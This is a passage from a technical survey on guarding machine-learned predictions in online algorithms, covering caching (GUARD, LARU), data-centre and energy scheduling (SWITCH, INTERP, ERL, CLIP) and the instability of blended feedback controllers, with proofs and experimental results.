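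The earlier example shows both cases. The cache holds A, B and C, and the program requests D, B and C in a loop. The wrong predictions are the same as before, and the last two columns differ only in the random eviction at the second request.

| Request | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions, GUARD draws A | Wrong predictions, GUARD draws C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Miss, black box evicts A | Miss, black box evicts B | Miss, black box evicts B |
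| B | Hit | Miss and error signal: GUARD evicts A, protects B | Miss and error signal: GUARD evicts C, protects B |
| C | Hit | Hit | Miss and error signal: GUARD evicts A, protects C |
| D, B, C, … | All hits | All hits | All hits |
| Total misses | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When D arrives, $U$ is empty, so a phase begins with A, B and C in $U$. If the predictions are correct, the policy evicts A and GUARD never intervenes. If they are wrong, the policy evicts B, which the program requests next. $U$ then contains A and C, and GUARD evicts one of them at random. If it evicts C, that is also a mistake, but at the next error signal only A is left to evict. In both cases the cache ends up holding B, C and D.

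The average under wrong predictions is 2.5 misses. Over 30 requests, BlindOracle without a guard would have had 30.

The protection lasts only until the next phase. If the program later requests a new page E, $U$ is empty, so a new phase begins and the black box chooses again. A black box that is always wrong can therefore cause a few extra misses in every phase.

### Why correct predictions never set off the error signal

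Suppose the black box follows Belady's rule perfectly and evicts page $x$. Of all the pages in the cache, $x$ is the one the program will need last. By the time the program returns to $x$, it has requested every page that stayed in the cache and every page that has arrived since, so $U$ is empty. GUARD then begins a new phase at step 2 and clears its record of evictions, so $x$ no longer counts as evicted in the current phase. The error signal never occurs, GUARD never protects a page, and the guarded cache behaves exactly like the unguarded one.

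Chen and colleagues prove this for a wider class of policies, which follow what they call the relaxed Belady rule. At any moment, Belady's rule would evict some of the cached pages before their next request and keep the others. A policy belongs to the class if, given perfect predictions, it always evicts pages of the first kind before pages of the second, though not necessarily in Belady's order. With perfect predictions, every policy in the class has as few misses as Belady's rule at every point in the sequence.

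The proof for the wider class is by contradiction. Suppose the policy evicts $x$, and the program returns to $x$ while some old page $y$ in the cache has still had no request. A policy that had evicted $y$ instead would have had the same hits and misses up to this point, but would now hit where the original misses. The original policy has the fewest misses possible, so this can't happen.

The class includes BlindOracle and two policies with more elaborate models. LRB, designed for content delivery networks, predicts which pages Belady's rule would evict and picks one of those at random. Parrot uses a neural network trained to imitate Belady's choices. The theorem doesn't cover caches whose pages differ in size or in the resources needed to load them. This limits its use on the web, where files differ in both.

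Only the consistency result depends on the policy being in this class. The worst-case bound holds for any choices the black box makes.

### Why the worst case is bounded

For each phase, the worst-case proof compares both GUARD and the optimum with $c$, the number of distinct *new* pages. A page is new if the program requests it during the phase and it was not in GUARD's cache when the phase began.

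The optimal policy has at least $c/2$ misses per phase on average, where $c$ is the number of new pages in the phase. Suppose that $h$ of the pages in the optimal cache are missing from GUARD's cache when the phase begins, and $h'$ are missing when it ends. The optimal cache starts with at most $h$ of the new pages, so it has at least $c-h$ misses. Every page in GUARD's cache at the end of the phase was requested during the phase, so the optimal cache must have held all of them at some point. It now lacks $h'$ of them, so it has evicted at least $h'$ pages and had at least $h'$ misses. The larger of $c-h$ and $h'$ is at least their average, $(c-h+h')/2$. When we sum over all phases, the $h$ and $h'$ terms cancel because each phase begins where the last one ended, leaving at least half the total number of new pages.

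GUARD has at most $(H_{k-1}+1)\,c$ misses per phase in expectation. Loading a new page can cause the black box to evict an old page that the program still needs. When the program returns to that page, GUARD evicts a random page from $U$, which the program may also need, and so on. Let $L(x)$ be the expected number of random evictions in the rest of this chain when $U$ contains $x$ pages. The random page is equally likely to be the first, second or last of these that the program will request. If it is the last, the chain ends. If it is the first, $x-1$ pages are left for the next draw. So

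$$L(x)\le 1+\frac1x\sum_{i=1}^{x-1}L(i),$$

which gives $L(x)\le H_x$. When the black box has made its first bad eviction, at most $k-1$ pages are left in $U$, so the whole chain has an expected length of at most $1+H_{k-1}$. In the three-page example this is $1+1.5=2.5$, exactly the average in the trace.

The black box can also evict a new page that the program soon requests again. GUARD then protects that page, so this can happen to each new page only once per phase. With careful counting, the total is still at most $H_{k-1}+1$ for each new page.

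Dividing GUARD's $(H_{k-1}+1)c$ misses by the optimum's $c/2$ gives a ratio of $2H_{k-1}+2$, slightly below the $2H_k+2$ in the table. The random choice is essential because if GUARD always evicted, say, the oldest page in $U$, someone could design a sequence in which that was the wrong page every time.

The proof also shows that GUARD consults the black box on what to evict at most four times for every miss the optimal policy has, whereas BlindOracle has no such limit.

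### Results on recorded programs

Chen and colleagues tested GUARD by simulating a 2-megabyte processor cache on 13 memory traces from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs for measuring processor performance. Each item can go in only 16 places, so the cache behaves like many separate caches with $k=16$, for which GUARD's worst-case bound is about 8.8.

The experiments used four predictors. PLECO and POPU are simple statistical formulas. POPU predicts that a page that made up one in fifty past requests will be requested again after fifty steps. LRB uses decision trees, and Parrot uses its neural network. The table gives average misses relative to the optimum. "Switching" means following whichever of the learned policy and Marker has had fewer misses.

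| Predictor | LRU, no predictions | Learned policy alone | Switching | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLECO | 1.478 | 1.404 | 1.294 | 1.226 |
| POPU | 1.478 | 1.261 | 1.233 | 1.203 |
| LRB | 1.478 | 1.281 | 1.259 | 1.171 |
| Parrot | 1.478 | 1.363 | 1.315 | 1.338 |

With PLECO, GUARD removed 44% of the misses above the optimum, and with LRB it removed 39%. GUARD is designed to limit the worst case, but it also improved the average because these predictors are often wrong and it stops an error from repeating within a phase. Switching did slightly better than GUARD with Parrot. Switching also did better with PLECO on a dataset of bicycle trips with $k=100$, where the ratios were 1.860 for switching, 1.900 for GUARD and 2.277 for BlindOracle alone.

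None of these results is close to the worst-case bound, so they provide little evidence of how GUARD would behave under the kind of failure it is designed for. However, Chen and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to correct predictions on another dataset. GUARD matched the optimum without noise, and its ratio stayed bounded as the noise grew.

### Two later guards

No randomized rule can have robustness below $H_k$, so GUARD's bound was still about twice the limit. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, reduced the gap to a constant while keeping a consistency of 1.

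The method starts from OnlineMin, a randomized rule that achieves $H_k$ without predictions, and gives the black box a small budget for departing from it. It tracks which pages an optimal cache could be holding, given the requests so far. If the program requests any other page, even an optimal cache must miss, so the black box chooses what to evict and its budget resets to a small constant. At other misses, the black box chooses only if it has budget left or if recent evictions have gone well enough to increase it. Otherwise OnlineMin chooses. With the smallest budget, the terms in the proof add up to about 7.2 for $k=100$, compared with GUARD's 12.4. The method needs more computation, because its time per request grows with the logarithm of $k$.

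Despite its better bound, the new method did not do better on average. On the SPEC traces, with the smallest budget, its ratios were 1.249 with PLECO and 1.220 with POPU, both slightly worse than GUARD's ratios in the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper doesn't test GUARD directly, but its results for LRU and BlindOracle match the earlier ones exactly, so the comparison is probably fair. GUARD may still be the better choice for an engineer who expects ordinary workloads.

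Another guard gives up a good deal of worst-case protection to fit into existing software. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results that it can reuse if a later prompt begins with the same text. SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, keeps these results in a tree and evicts only from the ends of its branches, so that shared beginnings survive. In *Toward Robust and Efficient ML-Based GPU Caching for Modern Inference*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the existing guards don't suit such a cache. Switching between policies would require a second tree to simulate the policy not in use. GUARD's phases end only when every old page has been requested or evicted, which conflicts with the way the tree shares beginnings. A phase can also last indefinitely, so the record of evictions can grow without limit.

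The LARU method ends a phase after requests for $k$ different items. It uses the same error signal as GUARD, which is the return of an item that the black box evicted earlier in the same phase. When this happens, LARU makes one eviction by the LRU rule and halves the set of candidates from which the black box may choose for the rest of the phase, keeping those that LRU would evict soonest. With perfect predictions, LARU matches the optimum. In the worst case, its ratio is only within a constant factor of LRU's ratio of $k$, which is about the best a deterministic method can guarantee.

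Chen and colleagues ran LARU in SGLang with the model DeepSeek-R1 on 2,000 conversations from a company's logs. LARU cut the 99th-percentile wait for the first piece of the answer by 13.5% to 28.3% compared with LRU. They then reduced the predictor's training history from 100,000 samples to 100, which made its predictions very unreliable. A policy that followed these predictions blindly did far worse than LRU, while LARU stayed close to LRU's performance.

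They also tried a simpler safeguard in which LRU picks four candidates for eviction and the learned model chooses among them, as in a system for delivering YouTube videos. This too held up well under bad predictions, but it gained little from good ones because four candidates were too few. Zhao and colleagues warn that such restrictions may be useful in practice but have no proven competitive ratio until someone proves one for the specific rule.

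### A recipe for almost any online algorithm

GUARD's phases and error signal are specific to caching. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* has a much more general method, which turns almost any algorithm for decisions under an unknown future into a guarded one. The black box has to express its advice as a decision, such as "evict page C". For each request, the guard tosses a biased coin. With probability $\tau$ it follows the advice, provided the original algorithm could have made the same decision. Otherwise it lets the original algorithm decide. (A larger $\tau$ means more trust, the reverse of $\lambda$.)

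This avoids the problem with the single coin toss in the first section, because the guard tosses again for every request and the black box can choose only among options the original algorithm allows. In caching, that algorithm is Marker, so the black box can never evict a page Marker has protected. A bad eviction can still start a chain of others, but each toss gives Marker another chance to end it.

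The resulting cache has consistency $\min\{2/\tau,\,2H_k\}$ and robustness $\min\{2H_k/(1-\tau),\,k\}$. With $k=100$ and $\tau=1/2$, these are 4 and 20.7. GUARD has better consistency and robustness, so there is little reason to use the general method for caching beyond its simplicity.

It is more useful for problems that have no guard of their own. One example is online bipartite matching, where a website might have to assign each arriving visitor to an advertiser without knowing who will come next. Without advice, the best randomized algorithm guarantees about 63% of the largest possible number of matches. With $\tau=1/2$, the guarded version achieves at least 79% if all the advice is right and at least 50% if all of it is wrong. This was the first such result for visitors who arrive in the worst possible order.

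The method also measures advice quality by the probability $\beta$ that each piece of advice is bad, independently of the others. An adversary chooses what the bad advice is. In caching with $\tau=1/2$, the bound rises only from 4 to 4.4 if one piece of advice in ten is bad. These bounds hold over every stretch of the request sequence, up to an additive constant, so a separate monitor can change $\tau$ partway through if the black box seems to have become less reliable.

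The main weakness is the assumption that errors are independent, as the paper acknowledges. A model given an unfamiliar workload tends to make many errors in a row, often of the same kind. The bound for $\beta=1$, where all the advice is bad, still applies during such a run of errors, but the figure for one error in ten does not. The method also suits long sequences of decisions better than single ones such as ski rental.

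### When the cache is part of a larger system

GUARD's theorem covers only the number of misses. The claim that GUARD adds only constant work per request excludes the work of making predictions. How much this matters depends on how long a miss takes. In the language-model experiments, the predictor needed less than 10 milliseconds to assess 10,000 candidates, while users waited hundreds of milliseconds or more for an answer. In a processor cache, a miss takes well under a microsecond, so a predictor that slow would be useless, however accurate. The SPEC results include only misses, so they don't show that LRB's decision trees would make a real processor faster.

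Zhao and colleagues propose adding a fixed penalty for each call to the predictor to the total penalty for misses. If the penalty for a call is 5% of that for a miss, and the cache makes one call per miss, then even perfect predictions lead to a ratio of 1.05. No method that calls its predictor can then have a consistency of exactly 1, as long as the optimum it is compared with incurs no penalty for predictions. On the SPEC traces with PLECO, GUARD made about 62,000 calls on average, compared with about 79,000 for BlindOracle.

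The theorem also assumes that GUARD's choices don't affect later requests, because a random eviction protects the cache only if the next request doesn't depend on which page GUARD drew. Someone who could see the cache could keep requesting whatever page was missing, which would raise the worst-case ratio back to at least $k$. Feedback can also arise without an attacker. A slow response may lead a user to give up or try again, which changes later requests, and the predictor may then train on them. Zhao and colleagues point out that a bound in terms of the prediction error doesn't describe how the system's own decisions change that error over time.

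Larger systems often contain several guarded components, whose guarantees don't automatically combine. For components that run side by side and whose costs add up, Zhao and colleagues give two further conditions for combining them. First, each component's bound must hold whatever the other components have done. A component meets this condition if it makes fresh random choices and its bound covers every possible input. Second, the best possible cost for the whole system must be at least a fraction $b$ of the sum of the components' best possible costs. The system's worst ratio is then at most the largest component ratio divided by $b$. For two caches with ratios of 12.4 and 3, and $b=1/2$, the bound is 24.8. The fraction can be below 1 because each component's best possible cost depends on the inputs it actually receives, which another component's mistakes may have made harder.

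Worst-case guarantees are harder to provide for components in a chain. Many computers have a second, larger cache behind the first, and it receives only the requests that missed in the first. If the first cache evicts badly, the second receives a longer and different sequence of requests. The second cache's guarantee compares it with the best decisions for that sequence, and even those may perform far worse than a well-run pair of caches.

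Bounding the final cost requires showing that the best possible cost at each stage is at most some factor $d$ times the best possible cost at the stage before. The bound for the whole chain is the last component's ratio multiplied by all these factors. With two caches, a final ratio of 12.4 and $d=3$, the bound is about 37. The consistency and robustness of the separate caches don't determine $d$, so a chain of perfectly consistent components may not itself be perfectly consistent.

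Smoothness also requires that a small error in one component's output cause at most a proportionate error in the next component's input. It isn't obvious that caches satisfy this, since one different eviction can change which later requests miss and so reach the second cache.

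## Data centres and energy: guards where changing course costs money

A data centre operator decides every few minutes how many servers to keep on, knowing the current load but not future loads. Changing the number is expensive, because starting a server takes time and energy, and frequent stops and starts wear out the hardware. Power companies have a similar problem with generators, which are expensive to ramp up and down. Designing a guard for such a system involves a new difficulty, because switching between the advice and the fallback itself costs money.

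Let $x_t$ be the number of servers in round $t$, and $f_t(x_t)$ the running cost, which includes both electricity and the harm done by slow responses. If starting or stopping one server costs 1, the total cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f_t(x_t)+|x_t-x_{t-1}|\Big).$$

The operator sees $f_t$ before choosing $x_t$, but not later cost functions. With several data centres, $x_t$ is a list of numbers and the second term is the distance between two lists.

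Christianson and colleagues study this problem as *convex function chasing*. "Convex" means that the running cost of a weighted average of two decisions is never more than the same weighted average of their running costs. If running 100 servers costs 40 and running 200 costs 60, then running 150 costs at most 50.

Worst-case guarantees are weak here. The best general method that Christianson and colleagues list has a competitive ratio of $d+1$ for $d$ data centres, so for ten data centres its cost is only guaranteed to be at most 11 times the lowest possible cost.

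### Switching between the advice and the fallback

In caching, a guard can follow whichever policy has had fewer misses so far. Here that could be ruinous, because the two methods might be hundreds of servers apart and the guard would pay for the difference at every change. It has to change rarely. Christianson and colleagues' method, SWITCH, uses two numbers fixed in advance, $b>1$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

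1. Follow the advice until its total cost would exceed 1.
2. Move to the fallback's current decision, and follow the fallback until its total cost would exceed $\delta b$.
3. Return to the advice until its total would exceed $b^2$, then to the fallback until its total would exceed $\delta b^3$, and so on.

Both totals run from the first round, as if each method had been in charge the whole time.

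This is the search along a line from the first section, with the advice and the fallback as the two directions and money in place of distance. Switching from one to the other costs at most as much as going back to the starting point and out again, which is at most the sum of the two methods' total costs. With $b=2$ and $\delta=1$, the guarded system costs at most 9 times as much as the cheaper method, the same factor as for the walker who doubles each trip.

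With a smaller $\delta$, SWITCH makes shorter visits to the fallback and relies more on the advice. With well-chosen settings, it costs at most $3+O(\epsilon)$ times as much as the advice, where the operator can make $\epsilon$ as small as they like. This is consistency in the second sense, relative to the advice's own cost. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, however, the bound relative to the fallback grows like $1/\epsilon^2$.

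### Why no switching guard gets below 3

Suppose the load is so light for a while that any number of servers from 1 upwards is enough, and ignore the cost of electricity. The fallback starts 1 server and leaves it running. The advice starts 100 and then keeps adding more. A switching guard that has followed the advice can't stop at 120 servers, because it must always run the same number as either the advice or the fallback. The fallback's total cost stays at 1, so a guard with any finite robustness must eventually switch back to the fallback.

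If the guard turns back when the advice has reached 150 servers, it spends 150 on the way up and 149 on the way down. If the load then jumps and requires exactly 150 servers, the guard spends another 149, while following the advice adds no cost because it is already at 150. The guard's total cost is 448, compared with 150 for the advice, a ratio of 2.99. A looser robustness bound would only have let the guard follow the advice further before turning back.

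On a single line, staying with the fallback throughout would have cost 150, the same as following the advice. Christianson and colleagues cite an earlier method for the one-dimensional problem whose consistency can be as close to 1 as desired. Their proof that 3 is the limit for switching therefore needs many dimensions.

In one example, 10,000 settings all start at 0. An adversary fixes them one at a time at $+1$ or $-1$, always choosing the sign that the fallback was not leaning towards, so each choice costs the fallback at least 1. The advice goes straight to the final answer, a distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. After 300 settings have been fixed, a guard that stayed with the fallback has paid at least 300. A guard that moves to the advice earlier meets the same trap as before, with each leg of the trip close to 100 long. Either way, the ratio approaches 3 as the number of settings grows.

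The limit disappears in some special cases. If the set of allowed decisions only ever shrinks, a suitable fallback has a known ceiling on its total cost. The guard can then follow the advice until the advice has cost many times that ceiling, and switch permanently to the fallback. Christianson and colleagues show that this gives a consistency of $1+\epsilon$.

### Blending the two decisions

The trap works because a switching guard has to go the whole way back. INTERP, another method from the same paper, can stop in between. It too has two settings, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. In each round it compares the two running totals:

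- If the fallback's total is at least $\delta$ times the advice's total, the guard moves to the advice.
- Otherwise it stays at most as far from the fallback as it was, and then moves closer by $\gamma$ times what the advice has spent in this round.

Take $\gamma=\delta=0.1$. The fallback starts 10 servers and the advice starts 100. Since 10 is a tenth of 100, the guard follows the advice. The advice then adds 50 servers while the fallback does nothing, so the guard retreats by 5, to 95. If the load then requires 150 servers, the guard adds 55. It has spent 160 in total, and the advice has spent 150. A switching guard that followed the advice up to 150, went back to the fallback's 10, and then returned to 150 would have spent 430.

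If following the advice had instead continued to waste money, the guard would have finished moving to the fallback by the time the advice had cost another 900, and the whole move would have cost the guard 90.

With more than one dimension, the advice can also move sideways. When the advice moves diagonally, the guard, which is keeping its distance from the fallback, may go sideways first and outwards later, along the other two sides of a right triangle. If those sides are equal, their total length is $\sqrt2$ times the diagonal. INTERP's consistency is therefore $\sqrt2+\epsilon$ for ordinary straight-line distance, with $\epsilon=2\gamma+2\delta$.

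A third method, BDINTERP, removes the $\sqrt2$ and achieves a consistency of $1+\epsilon$ if the advice and the fallback are never more than a known distance $D$ apart. In a data centre, $D$ is at most the number of servers. The guard keeps its relative position between the two decisions, for example 30% of the way from the fallback to the advice, and then retreats a little as INTERP does.

| Guard | Cost relative to the advice | Cost relative to the fallback | Both bounds at $\epsilon=0.4$ |
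|---|---|---|---|
| SWITCH | $3+O(\epsilon)$ | $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ | 3.4 and 245 |
| INTERP | $\sqrt2+\epsilon$ | $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ | 1.8 and 139 |
| BDINTERP | $1+\epsilon$ | $O(D/\epsilon)$ | 1.4 and 124, if $D=10$ |

(The last two rows use $\gamma=\delta$. For BDINTERP, the unit of cost is one that the fallback's total is sure to reach.)

The figures relative to the fallback are proven upper bounds, and the usual outcome should be much better. Still, few operators would feel protected by a guarantee of at most 139 times the fallback's cost. Christianson and colleagues left open whether any guard can combine a consistency of $1+\epsilon$ with finite robustness when $D$ is unbounded.

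Blending also depends on convexity. If a halfway decision can be worse than either of the two it lies between, the argument fails. Christianson and colleagues cite a result for one such class of problems, where the robustness bound has to grow exponentially as $\epsilon$ shrinks. (In physical systems there is a further danger, since a blend of two stable controllers can itself be unstable.)

### Keeping a running budget

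An operator is more likely to ask for a guard that never costs more than, say, 50% above what the old method would have cost. Li, Yang and Ren (2023), in *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs*, start from that demand. Their guard, ERL, keeps a running budget of $1+\lambda$ times the fallback's total cost. In each round it chooses the decision closest to the advice among all those that satisfy

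$$C_{t-1}+f_t(x)+|x-x_{t-1}|+|x-s_t|\;\le\;(1+\lambda)\,F_t.$$

Here $C_{t-1}$ is what the guarded system has spent so far, $s_t$ is the fallback's decision, and $F_t$ is what the fallback would have spent by now if it had been in charge from the start. (A larger $\lambda$ means more trust here, the reverse of the ski-rental rule.)

The term $|x-s_t|$ is a *reserve*, money the guard sets aside to pay for a return to the fallback. In the next round, joining the fallback costs at most the reserve plus whatever the fallback spends, because moving there directly never costs more than going via the fallback's old position. So if the budget holds in one round, at least one decision will keep within it in the next, whatever the load.

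A three-round example shows what happens without the reserve. Suppose each server above or below the number the load requires costs 0.5 per round. The fallback matches the load, everything starts at 0 servers, and $\lambda=0.5$. Each cell for a guard gives that guard's number of servers and total cost so far.

| Round | Load | Fallback | Budget | Advice | Guard with reserve | Guard without reserve |
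|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 servers, total 30 | 45 | 40 servers | 36 servers, total 39 | 40 servers, total 45 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 servers, total 30 | 45 | 40 servers | 30 servers, total 45 | 40 servers, total 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 servers, total 50 | 75 | 30 servers | 30 servers, total 55 | 30 servers, total 70 |

In round 1, the guard without a reserve follows the advice fully and uses up its whole budget. In round 2, the load doesn't change, so the fallback spends nothing and the budget doesn't grow. The guard without a reserve now has 10 servers too many. Keeping them costs 5 and stopping them costs 10, so every choice exceeds the budget. The guard with a reserve stopped at 36 servers in round 1 and left 6 of its budget unspent, which is exactly what it needs to get back to 30 servers.

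In round 3 the load falls to 10, and the fallback stops 20 servers. The advice is to keep 30 running, and the guard now has room in its budget to do so. If the load returns to 30 in the next round, the fallback has to start those 20 servers again, which brings its total to 70. The guard's total stays at 55.

This guard does not guarantee good consistency in general. If the fallback costs nothing for the first ten rounds, the budget is zero for those rounds and the guard has to copy the fallback exactly, even if the advice is perfect and following it would already prepare for a peak.

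### When switching costs grow with the square of the change

For some equipment, one sudden large change costs far more than several small ones. A common model sets the switching cost at half the square of the change, and the simple reserve is then too small. Suppose the guard is 3 units behind the fallback, and the fallback moves 4 units further ahead. The fallback's move costs 8. The guard must now move 7 units to catch up, which costs 24.5. That is 16.5 more than the fallback's move, while closing the original gap of 3 units would have cost only 4.5.

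Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay*, worked out larger reserves for this case. Their guard, RCL, also handles running costs that become known late, as when a drone receives its target's speed over a poor radio link. Until the true cost is known, RCL sets aside the largest amount by which its choice could exceed the budget. It again guarantees a cost of at most $1+\lambda$ times the fallback's.

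With squared switching costs, no method can match perfect advice exactly and also have finite robustness, but Li and colleagues found that RCL can do both if the fallback's switching cost is at least some fixed amount in every round. The budget then grows steadily, and a large enough $\lambda$ lets the guard follow perfect advice from the start. When the fixed amount is small, the $\lambda$ needed is inversely proportional to it, so the guarantee may be weak. The guarantees also require running costs that are convex and smooth, which real equipment doesn't always have.

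### Tests on energy data

Li, Yang and Ren tested ERL on the scheduling of power generation. Each hour, a grid operator sets the output of its generators to meet the demand that wind and solar power don't cover. Mismatches and changes in output both cost money. The researchers used hourly weather records for 2015, trained a small neural network on January and February, and tested it on 24-hour stretches from later in the year. The budget was 1.4 times the cost of a fallback that matches demand each hour. The table shows costs from September to December relative to the cost of the best decisions in hindsight.

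| Method | Average | Worst case observed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.45 | over 50 |
| Fallback alone | 1.53 | 5.0 |
| Switching at a fixed threshold | 1.75 | 6.4 |
| ERL, network trained on its own | 1.70 | 6.1 |
| ERL, network trained together with the guard | 1.39 | 6.1 |

The guard cut the worst case from over 50 to about 6. But when the network had been trained without the guard, adding it made the average worse than with either the network or the fallback alone. A network trained this way produces sequences of decisions that make sense only if carried out in full, and the guard keeps interrupting them. When Li and colleagues put the guard inside the training loop, so that the network learned from the decisions actually taken, the average fell to 9% below the fallback's.

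This result qualifies the idea that a guard can be added to any black box. The worst-case bound holds for any network because it doesn't depend on the training, but good average performance may require retraining the network, which an operator who buys forecasts from an outside supplier can't do.

The test of RCL used public data on electric-vehicle charging, where the problem is to manage a charging station's battery. The fallback's cost averaged 1.60 times the optimum and reached 1.73 times at worst. The learned model alone averaged 1.07 times the optimum but reached 3.26. With $\lambda=1$ and a model trained together with the guard, RCL averaged 1.11 and reached 1.29 at worst. Its worst case was better than the fallback's because the model's good advice helped on the days that were hard for the fallback.

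### Moving computing jobs to cleaner hours

Some computing jobs, such as training a machine-learning model, can wait. The carbon emissions from a unit of electricity vary through the day, so an operator can pause a job when they are high and resume it when they fall. But the job must finish by a deadline, and pausing or resuming it also adds emissions.

The deadline changes what the guard must hold in reserve, because a guard that waits for cleaner power while the advice is to run the job falls behind and may have to finish during the worst hours. *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints* (Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a method called CLIP. CLIP's budget is $1+\epsilon$ times the cost of the *advice*, which guarantees consistency, and within that budget CLIP makes the worst case as good as possible.

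Suppose a job has 100 units of work, each unit emits between 1 and 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide depending on the hour, and pausing is free. In an hour when each unit emits 2 kilograms, the advice is to do 50 units immediately. In the best case for the advice, the other 50 units will emit 1 kilogram each, for a total of 150 kilograms. With $\epsilon=0.2$, CLIP's budget is 180 kilograms.

CLIP must do at least 40 units of work in this hour to be sure of staying within its limit of 180 kilograms. Those 40 units emit 80 kilograms. CLIP can count on doing 50 units later at the same low emission rate as the advice, which adds 50 kilograms. The 10 units by which it is behind the advice may have to run at the highest rate, which adds another 50 and brings the total to exactly 180. CLIP uses a rule from its fallback to decide how much to do above the minimum at the current emission rate. The rule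 accepts high rates for the first part of the job, so that some of it is done early, and accepts only lower rates as less work remains. When the time left is only just enough to finish, the job runs at full speed whatever the rate.

For this range of prices, the fallback alone has a competitive ratio of 1.89. CLIP with $\epsilon=0.2$ has a robustness of 2.96, and Lechowicz and colleagues proved that no method with the same consistency can do better. They also analysed a fixed blend, which always mixes the advice's decision with the fallback's in set proportions. At the same consistency, its robustness is 4.30. The running budget does better because it lets the guard depart from the advice whenever the budget has money left.

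Lechowicz and colleagues tested CLIP on artificial price sequences, with advice that ranged from perfect to deliberately harmful. They compared it with the fallback, the fixed blend and three simpler rules, and reported that it performed well. The test is limited because the prices were random, while real carbon intensity follows daily and seasonal patterns that a forecaster can learn.

*Learning-Augmented Competitive Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Online Allocation with Deadline Constraints* (Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) presents ST-CLIP, a method for jobs that can also move between data centres. Moving a job causes emissions that depend on the pair of data centres. These emissions needn't correspond to distances on a map, because network links don't follow geography. ST-CLIP therefore replaces the network with a randomly chosen tree that approximately preserves the emissions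 from each move. This weakens the guarantee by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of data centres, but apart from such factors the trade-off is the best possible. ST-CLIP picks the location at random using calculated probabilities, so its guarantee covers expected emissions, not those of each job.

In a simulation of a global network of data centres, Lechowicz and colleagues found that ST-CLIP did substantially better than simpler rules, even with imperfect forecasts. They note that their model handles one job at a time and has no capacity limits. An operator with thousands of flexible jobs would want to send many of them to the same clean data centre at the same hour, and separate guarantees for each job don't cover the case where the jobs don't all fit.

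## Feedback control: why two stable controllers can fail together

In the data-centre models, the load doesn't depend on how many servers are running, so a poor decision adds cost but doesn't change the later load. Controlling a moving machine is harder because each action changes the state from which the controller takes the next one, and one error can make later errors larger.

The standard example is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. A controller reads the state fifty times a second and each time pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. A slightly wrong push leaves the pole leaning further, so the next push has to correct more. With the dimensions used in the simulations below, a falling pole's angle doubles about every third of a second.

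A *feedback controller*, or *policy*, is a rule that turns the current state into an action. Here, we call it *stable* if the system returns to its target state after a disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that come with ten families of learning methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error without a model of how the system moves, it lists "none intrinsic".

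In this section, the black box is such a network, and the fallback is a controller that engineers derive from an approximate model. The obvious safeguard, a weighted average of the two actions, can be unstable even when both controllers are stable.

### Two stable controllers, one unstable blend

Near the target, many systems are roughly linear. If $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action, then $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$ for some fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. With a linear controller $u_t=-Kx_t$, the next state is $x_{t+1}=Fx_t$, where $F=A-BK$ is the *closed-loop matrix*. The controller is stable if repeated multiplication by $F$ shrinks every state to zero. Averaging the actions of two linear controllers also averages their closed-loop matrices.

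Suppose the state is a pair of numbers $(a,b)$ that should both be zero, and two controllers have the closed-loop matrices

$$F_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Controller 1 turns $(a,b)$ into $(4b,0)$ and then into $(0,0)$. Controller 2 turns $(a,b)$ into $(0,4a)$ and then into $(0,0)$. Each is stable and finishes in two steps.

| Step | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Average of the two | Alternating, 1 first |
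|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 16) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 8) | (64, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (16, 16) | (0, 256) |

Averaging the two controllers swaps the two numbers and doubles them, so the state doubles in size at every step unless it starts at zero. Alternating between the controllers is worse, multiplying the error by 16 every two steps. Each controller temporarily enlarges one of the errors, which is harmless only if the same controller also takes the next action.

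Engineers usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. The quantity $a^2+17b^2$ always falls under controller 1, and $17a^2+b^2$ always falls under controller 2. But a single step of controller 2 can multiply the first quantity by 272. If one convex quantity fell under both controllers, every blend of the two and every order of switching between them would also be stable.

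Giving the black box very little weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the entry in $F_2$ is 100 instead of 4. Controller 2 still brings every state to zero in two steps on its own, but a blend that gives it a weight of 1% multiplies the state by almost 4 every two steps. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. For almost any linear fallback and any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, some other linear controller is stable alone but makes the blend unstable.

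The theorem assumes at least two state variables and as many independent controls as state variables, so it doesn't cover the cart, which has four state variables and one force. A fallback that multiplies every state by the same factor is also an exception, because it is safe to blend with any stable linear controller. The theorem's wording omits this exception, although a lemma in its proof excludes the case.

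Slow switching works in the example, where the state reaches zero if each controller runs for at least two steps at a time. More generally, a system that switches controllers only finitely many times and ends with a stable one will eventually settle.

### A weight that only falls

Li and colleagues built their guard on this idea. The action is a blend,

$$u_t=w_t\,\hat u_t+(1-w_t)\,\bar u_t,$$

where $\hat u_t$ is the black box's action, $\bar u_t$ is the fallback's, and the weight $w_t$ can fall but never rise:

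1. The weight starts at 1, so the black box has full control.
2. At each step, the guard computes a candidate weight $w'$ from what has happened so far.
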